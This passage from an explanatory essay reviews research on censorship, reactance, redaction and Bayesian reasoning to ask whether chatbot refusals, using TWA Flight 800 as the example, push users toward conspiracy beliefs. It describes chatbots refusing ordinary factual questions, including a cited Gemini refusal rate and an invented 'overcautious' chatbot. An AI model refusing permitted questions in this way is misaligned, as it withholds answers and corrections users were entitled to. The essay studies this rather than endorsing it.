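The control figure for desire to hear the police speech is a calculation from the study's significance tests.

Censorship also increased support for mixed dormitories and desire to hear the speech, both measured on scales where lower scores meant more. Support averaged 7.21 in the control group and between 4.86 and 5.42 in the four censorship conditions. Desire to hear the speech averaged 10.46 in the control group and between 4.88 and 5.86 in the censorship conditions, and the censor's identity made no significant difference.

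In seven of the eight conditions, students wanted to hear the blocked speech more and leaned toward its position. The exception was the condition in which a liked, expert censor blocked a view the students already rejected. These students wanted to hear the speech less than the control group did. They also disagreed with it slightly more, though that difference was not significant.

The change in opinion about the police was large, but it did not turn the average student into a supporter of the ban. In the three conditions where censorship backfired, students who would otherwise have disagreed quite firmly ended up near 11, the midpoint of the scale, which is about where someone with no view would be. A similar change for Flight 800 would leave a skeptic unsure whether there was a missile, which is still a serious effect if the evidence points clearly to the fuel tank.

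Censorship also damaged the censor's reputation. On a scale from 1 (like) to 10 (dislike), the YM-YWCA's average rating worsened from 3.27 in the control conditions to 4.21 after it censored a speech. Its rating held up only in the exceptional condition. The John Birch Society was already unpopular, and its rating did not change.

### Reactance, balance or something else

Balance theory fits the exception well. The students liked the censor, had some reason to trust its judgment and already disagreed with the speech, so siding with the censor was easy. But the theory does not easily explain the results for the other liked censors. Students moved toward the position of the dormitory speech even when the YM-YWCA had supposedly studied the question for two years. Worchel and colleagues concluded that censorship triggers both balance and reactance, and that reactance usually has the stronger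 effect.

The reason for the exception is harder to identify. The students who heard about the two-year study learned that the censor had expertise, but also why it wanted the speech withheld and that the ban might be temporary. Any of these could have softened their reaction. Students didn't find the "expert" censors very expert, rating them 10.42 on a 21-point scale where 1 meant very expert. Rosenberg and colleagues also report that people are more likely to find a source threatening if it seems expert or authoritative, so expertise does not always help.

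Worchel and colleagues thought that a censor would gain nothing by giving reasons. Students in the exceptional condition rated the YM-YWCA's reason no better than students in the comparable condition did, yet they reacted in almost the opposite way. One rating and a dozen groups of students are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and not enough to decide whether a chatbot should explain its refusals.

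Worchel and colleagues also never measured reactance. They inferred it from the pattern of opinions, without asking students about anger or a threat to freedom. Dillard and Shen's questions came 30 years later. But students could also have reasoned that nobody bothers to suppress a weak speech, so this one probably had some merit. That would be closer to an inference of suppression, and it would have produced the same results in most of the conditions. Asking whether the censor had a good reason does not rule it out, because a student can think the reason is bad and still suspect that the censor was afraid of the speech.

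### Doubts about the old results

The control groups are a possible weakness. They were waiting for a speech that they knew would take a side, and Rosenberg and colleagues note that people tend to resist more when they sense a strong intention to persuade them. The control students may therefore already have been resisting the police speech, while the censored students no longer needed to. If so, some of the difference would reflect that resistance and not a reaction to censorship. Worchel and colleagues also surveyed a group that expected no speech, but reported only that these students disagreed with the ban on police and supported mixed dormitories. An average for that group would have helped a great deal in separating the two effects.

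The experiment was also small. The students answered in groups of three to five, and the researchers rightly treated each group as one observation, which left six observations per condition. All the participants were psychology students at one university in the early 1970s, when police presence on campus was a current political issue.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Hearing that a campus group had blocked a tape shifted opinion on the police by about 4.8 points, or nearly a quarter of the scale's range. By comparison, the black boxes in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment raised conspiracy belief by 4% of the scale's range. Readers in that experiment still saw the text, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, the 1975 result looks very large for such a brief announcement.

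There does not seem to be a direct replication of it. Worchel and Arnold's 1973 experiment offers some support, but two of the same researchers ran both experiments. Other findings from the same period have not held up well. *When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024) discusses a failed attempt by 39 laboratories, with 4,898 participants, to reproduce a classic result on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. Reactance is a different theory, so this failure isn't direct evidence against it, but the failure is a good reason not to rely heavily on a few small student experiments.

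Even if the censorship results are sound, they may not transfer to chatbots. Students knew which side the censored speech took, and they moved toward it. A user who asks whether a missile hit Flight 800 doesn't know what the chatbot would have said, and it would most likely have given the official account, that a fuel tank exploded. If people moved toward whatever message was blocked, a refusal should make them more sympathetic to that account. It can strengthen belief in the missile theory only if the user assumes the chatbot is withholding that theory or discouraging belief in it. Reactance theory doesn't explain why they would assume that.

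The students also had no way to hear the tape. Apart from resenting the censor, about all they could do to assert themselves was change their answers on a questionnaire a few minutes later. Because a chatbot user can open another tab, reactance may well be less likely to change their opinion directly and more likely to send them looking for other sources, some of which will be bad.

### What newer research suggests about the size of the effect

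Most modern research on reactance concerns persuasive messages, especially health advice. In a typical experiment, some people read a forceful message saying what they "must" do, and others read a milder version asking them to "consider" it. Researchers then measure reactance and ask whether people accept the advice. There are now enough of these experiments to combine their results in meta-analyses.

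*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants in total. The results broadly followed the theory but varied considerably between studies. Forceful language made people feel that their freedom was under threat. That feeling was associated with reactance, which was associated with less persuasion. The last link was consistent but relatively weak, according to *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), an article for the psychology news site PsyPost. Adding more threatening features to a message did not reliably make the reaction stronger.

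*Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025) analyzed 146 effect sizes from 33 studies and found a correlation of .20 between forceful language and reactance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The abstract reports that persuasion correlated at −.23 with anger and −.18 with negative thoughts, but it gives no single figure for reactance and persuasion.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much persuasion a forceful message loses through reactance. If forceful language affects persuasion only by way of reactance, which statisticians call full mediation, the overall effect is the product of the two links:

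.20 × −.23 = −.046, or about −.05.

The −.23 figure is for anger alone, so it would be more consistent to multiply it by Li and Shi's correlation between forceful language and anger, .21, which gives −.048. The same calculation for negative thoughts gives .17 × −.18, or about −.03. If half of the people who read a mild message accept its advice, a correlation of −.05 would mean that about 45% of those who read the forceful version do.

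The estimate could be off in either direction. People who disagreed with a message from the start may be both angrier and harder to persuade, in which case −.23 exaggerates the effect of anger. But imperfect measurement tends to make correlations look smaller than they are. A minority may also react much more strongly than average, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would reach many of them.

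*Ditch the directives*, Hong Kong Baptist University's press release about the study, claims much more than these numbers show when it says that forceful messages drive audiences to do "the exact opposite" of what they ask. A negative correlation shows only that angrier people were less persuaded, and they may still have moved toward the advice. In *Message reactance as a mediator of effects of alcohol and cancer risk messages* (2026), for example, participants showed more reactance when a message stated with high certainty that alcohol causes cancer. The reactance lowered their perception of the risk by 0.11, but the wording directly raised it by 0.54, so reactance took away only part of the benefit. Rode (2022) notes that although messages about the scientific consensus on climate change may provoke reactance in conservatives, meta-analysis has found no evidence that they backfire.

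Rejecting advice is also quite different from adopting a forbidden claim. A smoker who resents a leaflet can keep smoking, whereas a user who comes to believe in the missile because of a refusal has to take up a new belief. The meta-analyses also compare forceful wording with mild wording, and all the participants could read the whole message. A chatbot can be polite and still withhold everything the user asked for, so −.05 does not estimate a refusal's effect on belief. According to Hong Kong Baptist University, reactance was stronger when messages were text only and when they concerned things that people do regularly. Both conditions would apply to someone who types questions into a chatbot every day, but neither shows whether that person would resent a missing answer as much as an unwelcome order.

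## What users infer when information is withheld

A refusal can also change a belief without making anyone angry. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a missile hit TWA Flight 800 and reads "I can't answer that" may wonder why it refused. If they think a refusal is more likely when the missile theory is true than when it is false, they can reasonably treat the refusal as evidence and believe the theory somewhat more. How much more depends on their assumptions about when chatbots refuse, and they can easily overestimate how strong the evidence is.

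### Bayes' rule and the Flight 800 question

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. It is simplest when written with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is the chatbot's refusal, so the ratio is the probability of a refusal if a missile hit the plane, divided by the probability of a refusal if no missile did. A ratio above 1 strengthens the belief that a missile hit the plane, a ratio below 1 weakens it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

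As an invented example, suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that a missile hit the plane, which is odds of 1 to 9. The user guesses that the chatbot would refuse to discuss the theory 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Because the user thinks a refusal is twice as likely if the theory is true, a refusal doubles the odds to 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 9), or about 18%.

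| What happens | Probability if a missile hit the plane | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterward, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, from a chatbot that the user thinks refuses fairly often | 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% |
| Refusal, from a chatbot that the user thinks rarely refuses without a reason | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |
| Refusal that the user expected whatever the truth | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
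| Rebuttal with evidence | 28% | 70% | 0.4 | 4% |

In the first case, a refusal leaves the user 14 percentage points more confident in the missile theory than a rebuttal would. Eight of those points come from what the user infers from the refusal, and the other six come from not hearing the rebuttal.

The probabilities are the user's own guesses and may be quite different from the real ones. But if a chatbot refuses 40% of questions about false theories, it can refuse questions about true ones at most 2.5 times as often, because it cannot refuse more than 100% of them. The ratio for a refusal therefore cannot exceed 2.5. Gemini refused roughly 40% of the questions in the Queensland audit, most of which were about unfounded theories. For a user who knew this, a refusal could raise a 10% belief to at most 22%.

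Users can also count the same evidence several times. Someone who rewords the question and gets four refusals might treat each as a new sign that the theory is true. If each refusal were independent and doubled the odds, the four together would multiply the odds by 16 and raise the belief from 10% to 64%. But if a single rule or filter caused all four refusals, the last three add almost no evidence.

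### Blanket, selective and sudden refusals

A chatbot that refuses every question about plane crashes gives the user no evidence about Flight 800. If it discusses theories about Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014, but not theories about Flight 800, the difference needs an explanation. So does a sudden change, as when America.gov's chatbot stopped saying who won the 2020 election. But even an order to stop discussing the election would be very little evidence that anyone stole it.

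US government agencies have faced this problem for decades. The Freedom of Information Act requires them to release records on request unless an exemption applies, but sometimes even admitting that a record exists would reveal a secret. The usual solution is to "neither confirm nor deny" that the record exists. *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the Office of Government Information Services, the part of the US National Archives that helps resolve disputes over such requests, traces this reply to the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA had built to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA hid the ship's purpose behind a story about deep-sea mining, and it gave this reply when a journalist requested related records in 1975.

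Agencies still give "Glomar responses", which neither confirm nor deny that records exist, most often to protect national security or someone's privacy. They usually give them without searching for the records, so the reply cannot depend on what a search would find. *Greenspan vs USA* (2025), a US court opinion, describes the FBI giving this reply to a man who sought records about other people. The FBI's letter called the reply standard and added that it "should not be taken to mean that records do, or do not, exist". If the FBI gave this reply only when it had a file on someone, the reply would reveal that the file existed.

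The wording has to be consistent too. Congress has excluded certain records from the act, and the Department of Justice wants every reply to include a standard notice about such records, whether or not the agency has left any out. Older guidance, which the department followed for more than 25 years, warned that the form of a reply could undermine the secrecy of excluded records. A chatbot would create the same problem if it used one sentence to refuse dangerous requests and a slightly different one for topics its operator had banned.

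A blanket policy makes a refusal uninformative only to people who know about the policy. The CIA lists on its website ten subjects on which it will neither confirm nor deny anything. Someone who asks a chatbot about Flight 800 usually sees only their own conversation, so they can't tell whether it also refuses to discuss other crashes. A developer could publish a list like the CIA's, but few users would read it, so a short statement of the policy in each refusal would probably inform more people. Blanket refusals also withhold corrections from everyone who asks about a covered subject.

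The original case is not very reassuring either, because people who took the CIA's refusal to confirm or deny anything as a sign of a secret were right. Newspapers had already reported the submarine operation before the CIA refused, and the reports were true.

### What the chatbot would have to know

The CIA knew about the submarine, but a chatbot has learned mostly from public text and has no access to secret Navy records. Its refusal to discuss Flight 800 can depend on what really happened only if someone who knows the secret has influenced the developer or operator, or if the truth has left some trace in the chatbot's training text.

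Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot refuses 30% of questions like this one because its training has made it overcautious. Suppose also that if the Navy did shoot down the plane, there is a 5% chance that officials have persuaded the developer to block the topic, in which case the chatbot always refuses. The probability of a refusal if the missile theory is true is then:

5% + (95% × 30%) = 33.5%

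Dividing this by 30% gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which raises the user's belief from 10% to 11%. To get a ratio of 6 from a chatbot that otherwise refuses only 10% of the time, the user would have to think there was a 56% chance that a Navy missile would lead officials to silence the chatbot. That is much harder to accept than the vague feeling that the chatbot must be hiding something.

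A Navy spokesperson's refusal to comment would be stronger evidence of a missile launch than the same words from a chatbot, because the Navy would know whether it had fired one. The refusal might still not be strong evidence, since armed forces routinely decline to discuss their operations. The difference between the two sources matters when interpreting the redaction experiments, in which the government appeared to be withholding the information.

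### The redaction experiments

Nyhan and colleagues drew on lay epistemic theory, which holds that people explain what they see by forming and testing "if-then" hypotheses. They expected people to reason roughly that if the government has blacked out part of a document, it must have something to hide.

The first experiment ran online in spring 2014 with 2,524 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. All of them read a paragraph presenting both the official explanation of the crash and the missile theory. Two randomly chosen groups then read three genuine government documents that supported the official explanation: a transcript of radio conversations around the time of the crash, a summary of the radar evidence, and the conclusion that the fuel tank had exploded. For one of these groups, the researchers had added black boxes that looked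 like redactions but covered only blank space. The control group read recipes from a 1930s cookbook instead.

Participants then rated the likelihood of five statements from 1 to 6. The statements covered mechanical failure, government involvement, a US military missile, the thoroughness of the investigation and a cover-up. The researchers averaged the ratings so that higher scores meant more belief in a conspiracy. They also counted the participants whose average was above the midpoint.

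In August 2015, Nyhan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,515 new participants. This time, the group that saw the black boxes also read a note giving the government's supposed reason for them, which was to avoid revealing details of airline procedures and military operations that would threaten aviation safety and national security.

| What participants read | Average belief, 2014 | Above the midpoint, 2014 | Average belief, 2015 | Above the midpoint, 2015 |
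|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes (control group) | 2.60 | 26% | 2.64 | 29% |
| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 | 24% | 2.50 (with a reason) | 24% |
| The same documents without boxes | 2.32 | 18% | 2.35 | 20% |

In both experiments, the documents reduced belief in a conspiracy, but the black boxes offset much of that reduction. In 2014 the boxes offset about 70% of it, and the group that saw them did not differ significantly from the control group. In 2015 the group that saw the boxes believed in a conspiracy significantly less than the control group did. Belief did not rise above the control group's level in either year.

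It is unclear whether the stated reason explains the better result in 2015, when the boxes took away only about half of the benefit. Everyone who saw black boxes that year also saw the reason, so the only comparison is with different people 15 months earlier. The boxes raised average belief by 0.19 points in 2014 and 0.14 in 2015, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The reason was also awkward for this subject, because a reader who suspected the Navy might not be reassured that the government was protecting details of military operations.

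In 2014, the boxes raised agreement by 0.27 points that the government was covering up the cause, and also raised agreement by 0.23 points that a military missile had hit the plane. In 2015, the increases were 0.18 and 0.15 points.

Inattention does not seem to explain the results. In 2014, people averaged 285 seconds on the documents with boxes and 287 seconds on those without. But the researchers never asked participants what they thought of the boxes, and some may have been annoyed rather than suspicious. Nyhan and colleagues call for more research on how people react to redactions.

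### Two readings of the same result

These results have two possible explanations under the Bayesian model, and they lead to different predictions for chatbots. One is that readers took the black boxes as evidence for the conspiracy. If the documents alone had a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and the boxes had a ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 0.8. That would lower a 10% belief to about 8%, compared with 4% for the documents alone. This resembles the experimental results, in which belief stayed below the control group's level but well above the level it reached without the boxes.

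The other explanation is that the boxes made readers trust the documents less, without being evidence of anything themselves. Readers may have thought the missing passages could change the meaning of the rest. The documents' ratio would then weaken from 0.4 to 0.8, and belief would again fall to 8%.

If withholding information is itself evidence, a refusal that a reader considers twice as likely when a claim is true as when it is false would raise their belief in the claim from 10% to 18%. If withholding only makes readers discount the text around it, their belief would stay at 10%, because a direct refusal contains no correction to discount. Neither redaction experiment could distinguish these possibilities, because neither included a group that learned the government was withholding everything and read no documents.

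Nyhan and colleagues think that real redactions would have a larger effect than their fake ones, which hid nothing. This seems likely, because real redactions can remove a sentence's most important words. In a 2016 post in *New Monkey Cage*, Nyhan and two of the students who worked on the experiments give the example of a classified section of a 2002 congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks. The US government allegedly kept these "28 pages" secret to protect its relationship with Saudi Arabia, but the secrecy fed claims that it was suppressing evidence of Saudi involvement. The government had withheld a specific passage on a sensitive subject, so people had better reason for suspicion than the participants in the experiments did, though they could not tell from the secrecy alone what the passage said.

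### How people judge someone who won't answer

People can react strongly when someone declines to answer a question, even when the worst possible answer would be no worse than the alternative. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on people who choose not to disclose something about themselves. Discover Magazine's *We Don't Trust People Who Withhold Personal Information* describes one in which participants compared two potential dates who had filled out a questionnaire about bad behavior, such as stealing and insurance fraud. One admitted to doing all five things on the questionnaire equally often. The other gave the same answer to three of the questions and marked "Choose not to answer" on the other two.

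Almost 80% of participants preferred a person who had answered every question to one who had not, even when the first admitted to often behaving badly. In another experiment, 89% would rather hire an applicant who admitted to once getting an F, the lowest possible grade, than one who declined to reveal their lowest grade. Leslie John told the Harvard Gazette (2016) that she was very surprised that people kept choosing the person who revealed everything, since there was a good chance the other one was better.

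These choices make more sense as judgments of character than as guesses about the missing answers. John and colleagues found that choosing to hide something made people seem less trustworthy. In a game with real money, participants sent less to partners who had left personal questions unanswered. According to Discover Magazine, they were somewhat kinder when a computer error had caused the gaps, but still preferred people with complete answers. An error message from a chatbot might therefore cause less distrust than a refusal, if the user believes it. When ChatGPT failed to produce the name David Mayer, many people did not believe the cause was an error.

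The experiments studied people who withheld facts about themselves, so they mainly suggest that a refusal could damage trust in the chatbot or its developer. That distrust could still affect beliefs about Flight 800 by making a later rebuttal less persuasive. If it weakened the rebuttal's likelihood ratio from 0.4 to 0.7, the rebuttal would lower a 10% belief to about 7% instead of 4%.

Economists have studied silence using disclosure games, in which one player knows something and decides how much of it to reveal to another. In theory, the second player should assume the worst about anything left out. Hagenbach and Saucet (2025), in *Motivated Skepticism*, give the example of a statement that a student is "in the top ten". A student who came first would say so. The runner-up would then also want to give an exact rank, to avoid being taken for someone lower, and the same reasoning applies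 to every rank above tenth. A reader should therefore conclude that the student came tenth.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that players who held information mostly revealed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it was not. Without repeated feedback, many of the other players were not suspicious enough when information was withheld. The apparent conflict with the dating experiments arises because the two lines of research measure different things. People can dislike someone for refusing to answer and still be bad at working out what the answer was.

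What users want to believe also affects what they infer. In 2,000 games, Hagenbach and Saucet had some players guess a rank that reflected their performance on an intelligence test, and others guess a rank that had no meaning. Players read vague messages less skeptically when skepticism implied that they had done badly on the test. They were not significantly more skeptical when it implied that they had done well, possibly because they were already about as skeptical as they could manage. By analogy, someone with relatives in the Navy might be slow to see a refusal as a bad sign. The study does not support the idea that people who want to believe in the missile will read more into a refusal than others do.

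The prediction that people will reveal everything assumes that the player with the information knows the truth, can prove it without giving anything up, and gains if the other player believes one thing rather than another. These assumptions fit chatbots badly. A government accused of shooting down an airliner comes much closer to meeting them, because it would know what happened and would be eager to clear its name.

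### When agreement stops being evidence

Withholding information can also weaken the evidence that remains. One philosophical argument for this concerns the removal of misinformation from social media. People who cannot judge technical evidence for themselves often rely on whether experts agree. That agreement is useful evidence because experts would probably disagree publicly if the claim were doubtful. If someone removes the dissent, the experts will seem to agree whether or not they do.

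Suppose a user finds that every aviation expert quoted online rejects the missile theory, and thinks such agreement had an 80% chance of occurring if the theory is false and a 10% chance if it is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.125, which lowers an initial 10% belief in the theory to 1.4%. Now suppose the user also thinks there is a 50% chance that a moderator would have removed any dissent. Agreement would then appear 90% of the time if the theory is false and 55% of the time if it is true. The ratio rises to 0.61, and the same 10% belief falls only to 6.4%.

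Even if the moderator in this example removed nothing, or removed only false posts, the realistic possibility of removal makes the agreement less convincing. In the same way, a user who has seen a chatbot refuse to discuss arguments for the missile theory has some reason to discount its later assurance that investigators agree. If the chatbot had instead begun with the streaks of light that witnesses reported and explained what investigators made of them, the user could see that it was not leaving out the other side.

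Filtering information can also improve the evidence people see, as when a parent keeps unreliable sources away from a child. A genuine document about Flight 800 would be less convincing if fakes were everywhere, and removing the fakes would restore some of its value. Whether a filter helps or harms depends on how accurate it is and on whether users have good reason to trust the people who run it. Users can also look for evidence that has not passed through the filter. Anyone can read the published accident report, and a chatbot's refusal does not weaken it.

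### When suspicion makes a theory immune to evidence

Users can reasonably take silence as a sign that a claim is true if whoever is withholding the information knows the answer, could easily disprove the claim if it were false, and does not usually stay silent about false claims. A general-purpose chatbot that refuses to discuss a plane crash usually doesn't meet these conditions, because it has no secret knowledge of the crash.

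A person reasons badly if they count every possible reply in favor of the theory, treating a refusal as a sign that the chatbot is hiding the truth and a rebuttal as a sign that it is repeating the cover story. By Bayes' rule, if a refusal is evidence for the missile theory, then getting an answer must be evidence against it, at least until the user reads the answer. In the first example, the chatbot refused 60% of the time if the theory was true and 30% if it was false, so it answered 40% of the time if the theory was true and 70% if it was false. The ratio of 40% to 70% is 0.57, so getting an answer should lower the belief from 10% to about 6%.

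A more careful believer might say that the rebuttal proves nothing either way, because conspirators would make the chatbot deny everything. This is consistent, but the more likely a cover-up is to produce a denial, the less likely it is to produce a refusal. Someone who expects conspirators to order denials therefore cannot also treat a refusal as a typical sign of a cover-up.

Adding accomplices to a theory can protect it from a particular piece of evidence, but it also makes the whole story less likely. To explain away all the evidence, a believer may have to assume that the accident investigators, the FBI and eventually an AI company are part of the cover-up. If there is a 10% chance that a missile hit the plane, and a 10% chance that such a cover-up would include the AI company, the chance that both are true is only 1%.

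Yet official denials are sometimes false, and not everyone who doubts them is beyond persuasion. The CIA's mining story was a cover, and someone who distrusted it in 1974 would have been right. Independent evidence exposed it after burglars stole files from Howard Hughes, the billionaire whose company had provided the cover. The files included his agreement with the CIA. A suspicion becomes self-sealing only when its holder would not count any such discovery, or a long search that found nothing, against it.

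Most people in the redaction experiments do not seem to have taken every official statement as part of the cover-up, since average belief in a conspiracy fell when they read the government's own documents in full.

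## Which users take withholding as a sign of truth

Two people who ask a chatbot about TWA Flight 800 and read "I can't answer that" can draw opposite conclusions. One, who thinks chatbots avoid embarrassing truths, might take the refusal as evidence that a missile hit the plane. The other might think chatbots avoid harmful falsehoods and guess that a refusal is half as likely if the missile theory is true as if it is false. That likelihood ratio of 0.5 would lower a 10% belief in the theory to about 5%.

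Both users have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but they disagree about why chatbots refuse. Censorship researchers have found both interpretations, sometimes in the same study. Hardly any of their work involves chatbots, and in much of it people hear that a claim was censored and then read it anyway.

### Headlines about forbidden knowledge

Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines*, describes three studies that Victoria Parker and four colleagues published as *Alluring or Alarming?*. In one study, 1,000 people, half liberal and half conservative, read three headlines about COVID-19, covering the virus's possible origin in a laboratory, alternative treatments and the risks of vaccines. Some participants, chosen at random, read neutral headlines, such as one about new reports on the possible risks of mRNA. The others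 read versions that presented the same subjects as forbidden. One said that the truth about the laboratory "is being kept from you" and offered information that "NO ONE" may talk about.

Participants used 11-point scales to rate how attractive, believable and censored the headlines seemed. Conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals on all three, whichever version they read. The forbidden version widened the political gap, mainly by making liberals less interested in the headlines and less inclined to believe them. Conservatives' ratings stayed high, perhaps because they already assumed that these subjects were censored and so learned nothing new from the forbidden version.

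Parker's team also asked 390 people to imagine that someone had censored information on the same subjects, and to say what that would mean. Liberals tended to assume the information was false or harmful, while conservatives tended to assume it was valuable and that powerful people were suppressing it. The researchers call the conservative reading a "reactance" interpretation, but their questions come closer to measuring whether people infer suppression, because they were about what censorship implies, not about anger or a threatened freedom.

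The remaining study tested whether a claim of censorship affects how people read evidence. All 973 participants saw a fictional headline about vaccine risks, framed either as forbidden or neutrally, followed by a fictional article with data. To read the data correctly, they had to compare rates. For example, if 200 of 1,000 vaccinated people and 75 of 250 unvaccinated people develop severe symptoms, more vaccinated people are ill, but their rate is lower (20% versus 30%).

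Conservatives who had read the forbidden headline were more likely than conservatives who had read the neutral headline, or liberals who had read either one, to conclude wrongly that vaccination increased the risk. This is the best evidence in the three studies that a claim of censorship can move people toward the censored view. It also suggests that this may happen because people who expect a suppressed truth stop at the larger number, which fits their expectation.

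All the headlines made claims that appealed more to conservatives than to liberals, so the studies cannot show whether conservatives are generally quicker to treat censorship as a sign of truth or whether people of any politics do so for claims they already like. With a headline about an oil company hiding its research on pollution, liberals might well have been the quicker group.

### An accusation of censorship that lowered credibility

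In Singapore, an accusation of censorship had the opposite effect to the one the researchers expected. Kuru and Zhang (2026), in *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?*, report an experiment from January 2024 with 900 adults. Most participants read a false claim about COVID-19 vaccines or genetically modified food, written either plainly or to look scientific, with a formal tone, made-up statistics and a table of results. Half of these articles ended with a paragraph claiming that the media and big pharmaceutical companies were censoring these facts. A control group read about the rules of baseball.

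Participants rated the credibility of what they had read, and Kuru and Zhang converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares each version's average credibility with that of the baseball article.

| Version of the false claim | Without the accusation | With the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Scientific-looking | −0.01 | about −0.07 |

The last figure is calculated from the differences that Kuru and Zhang report. The accusation lowered credibility by about 0.03 for the plain version and 0.06 for the scientific-looking one. These effects are small, but they are the opposite of what someone presenting a claim as suppressed truth would want. The accusation also did not make people see vaccines or modified food as riskier. The scientific-looking article made people less willing to eat modified food only when it came without the accusation.

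The accusation came with capital letters and exclamation marks, as such accusations often do online, so participants may have reacted to the tone rather than to the idea of censorship. The liberals in Parker's study may also have reacted to tone, since the headlines they read had words in capitals.

Kuru and Zhang found a possible exception among people who scored high on "scientific populism", the belief that self-serving elites control science and suppress dissent. One statement on the scale is that scientists are "in cahoots with politics and business". In this group, people who saw the scientific-looking article combined with the accusation reported lower intentions to get vaccinated and to eat modified food. Only the vaccination result remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, and Kuru and Zhang call the finding provisional.

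Two other results are reasons to treat this exception cautiously. People hostile to scientists did not find the articles more credible when an accusation was attached, so the exception applies to their intentions but not their stated beliefs. Without the accusation, such people were more willing to get vaccinated after the scientific-looking article than after the plain one, which is an odd response to an argument against vaccines.

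### Restricted freedom and belief in conspiracies

Across countries, people who feel less free seem more inclined to believe in conspiracies. In *Free from conspiracies*, Siemiątkowski, Gkinopoulos and Bilewicz (2025) compared surveys of conspiracy belief with scores on the Human Freedom Index, which rates countries on matters such as the rule of law and freedom of expression. Belief was lower in freer countries, both among 6,353 people in 36 countries and among 44,458 people in 52 countries.

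These are only correlations, and unfree countries differ in other ways. For example, they may well have more real conspiracies. In *The Impact of Freedom of Speech on Conspiracy Beliefs*, Bertin, Tognon and colleagues (2026) studied 68 countries and also found more conspiracy belief in those with less freedom of speech. But the link was no longer significant once they controlled for corruption and electoral democracy.

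Bertin and colleagues then ran four experiments, which Hedrih (2025) describes in *Conspiracy beliefs are higher in societies with lower freedom of speech*. In one, 190 Americans imagined living in a fictional country. Some read that it filtered opinions online, persecuted journalists and spied on its citizens, while others read that it had independent media and allowed peaceful protest. All then read that an opposition leader, the favorite in the coming election, had died in a car crash that the government called an accident. Those who had read about the repressive country were more likely to believe the government was involved. A similar experiment with 90 Belgian students had the same result, and the students who read about the repressive country also scored higher on conspiracy beliefs in general.

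But as Hedrih points out, a government that persecutes people for their opinions may well be more likely to kill a rival. Participants could therefore have reached their conclusion even if they were not especially sensitive to censorship.

The other two experiments concerned France. In one, 436 French speakers saw an infographic on freedom of speech in various countries, with altered figures for France. Participants noticed the difference, but it had no effect on their conspiracy beliefs. The researchers suspected that people hadn't believed bad news about their own country, so they presented the figures to 498 new participants as projections for the future. This time, conspiracy belief was higher among those who saw freedom declining than among those who saw high freedom or a control version. Bertin and colleagues registered their plans for both experiments in advance, which makes the final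 result more credible than most second attempts, though it appeared only after they revised the design.

Siemiątkowski and colleagues ran one experiment, with 246 people in Poland. They asked one group to describe three rules that left them no choice and made them feel more restricted than people in other countries. Another group described three rules that gave them options and made them feel less restricted. A control group skipped the task.

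| Average belief | Restricted | Control | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| General conspiracy beliefs (scale 1–6) | 3.62 | 3.14 | 2.75 |
| Scientists cover up the dangers of vaccines (1–7) | 4.44 | 3.65 | 2.66 |
| Conspiracies cause financial crises (1–7) | 4.70 | 4.22 | 3.69 |

All the differences between groups were significant except the one between the restricted and control groups on financial crises. For vaccines, thinking about restrictions raised belief by 13% of the scale's range compared with the control group, more than three times the effect of the black boxes in Nyhan and colleagues' first experiment. That is a large effect for three minutes of writing, but participants were told to dwell on a grievance, and those who thought of vaccination rules would already have had vaccines in mind. A user who gets one refusal about a plane crash has much less reason to feel aggrieved.

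In a separate survey of 592 people, Siemiątkowski and colleagues found that anger about politics statistically explained part of the link between feeling unfree and believing in conspiracies, while feeling little control over one's life did not. This is consistent with reactance, of which anger is a main component, but a survey cannot show that the anger came before the beliefs.

### Memories of losing freedom

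Past restrictions may affect how people react to new ones. *Triggering memories of lost freedom sparks anger and belief in bogus conspiracies* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of this idea that Marie-Jeanne Leonard and Frederick Philippe ran in Quebec during the pandemic. They had 141 people read about Alex, who goes to a grocery store to buy flour without wearing the compulsory mask. In one version, Alex buys the flour. In another, an employee refuses to sell it and escorts Alex out, and in the harshest version the employee also screams. Participants then described a memory that the story brought to mind. A week later, they said how much they agreed with seven conspiracy theories about COVID-19.

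Among people who had read about a refusal, those whose memories involved more frustration at not being free to choose were more likely to endorse the theories. This link did not appear among people who had read that Alex bought the flour. The researchers assigned the stories at random but not the memories, so this result is partly a correlation. People who already distrusted the authorities may have recalled worse experiences.

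Leonard and Philippe's *Priming Need–Frustrating Memories Sparks Conspiracy Beliefs* also reports an experiment with 213 people. All of them read the harshest story and described a memory. A week later, while they did a computer task, the researchers flashed words from either their own memory or someone else's for 60 milliseconds, too briefly to read. Everyone then read a fake tweet with an invented conspiracy theory. People shown words from their own memories of frustrated freedom were more likely to agree with the tweet, get angry about it and want to share it. If this holds up, a reminder of an old restriction can help produce belief in a completely new claim. But the effect depends on words that people cannot consciously read, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

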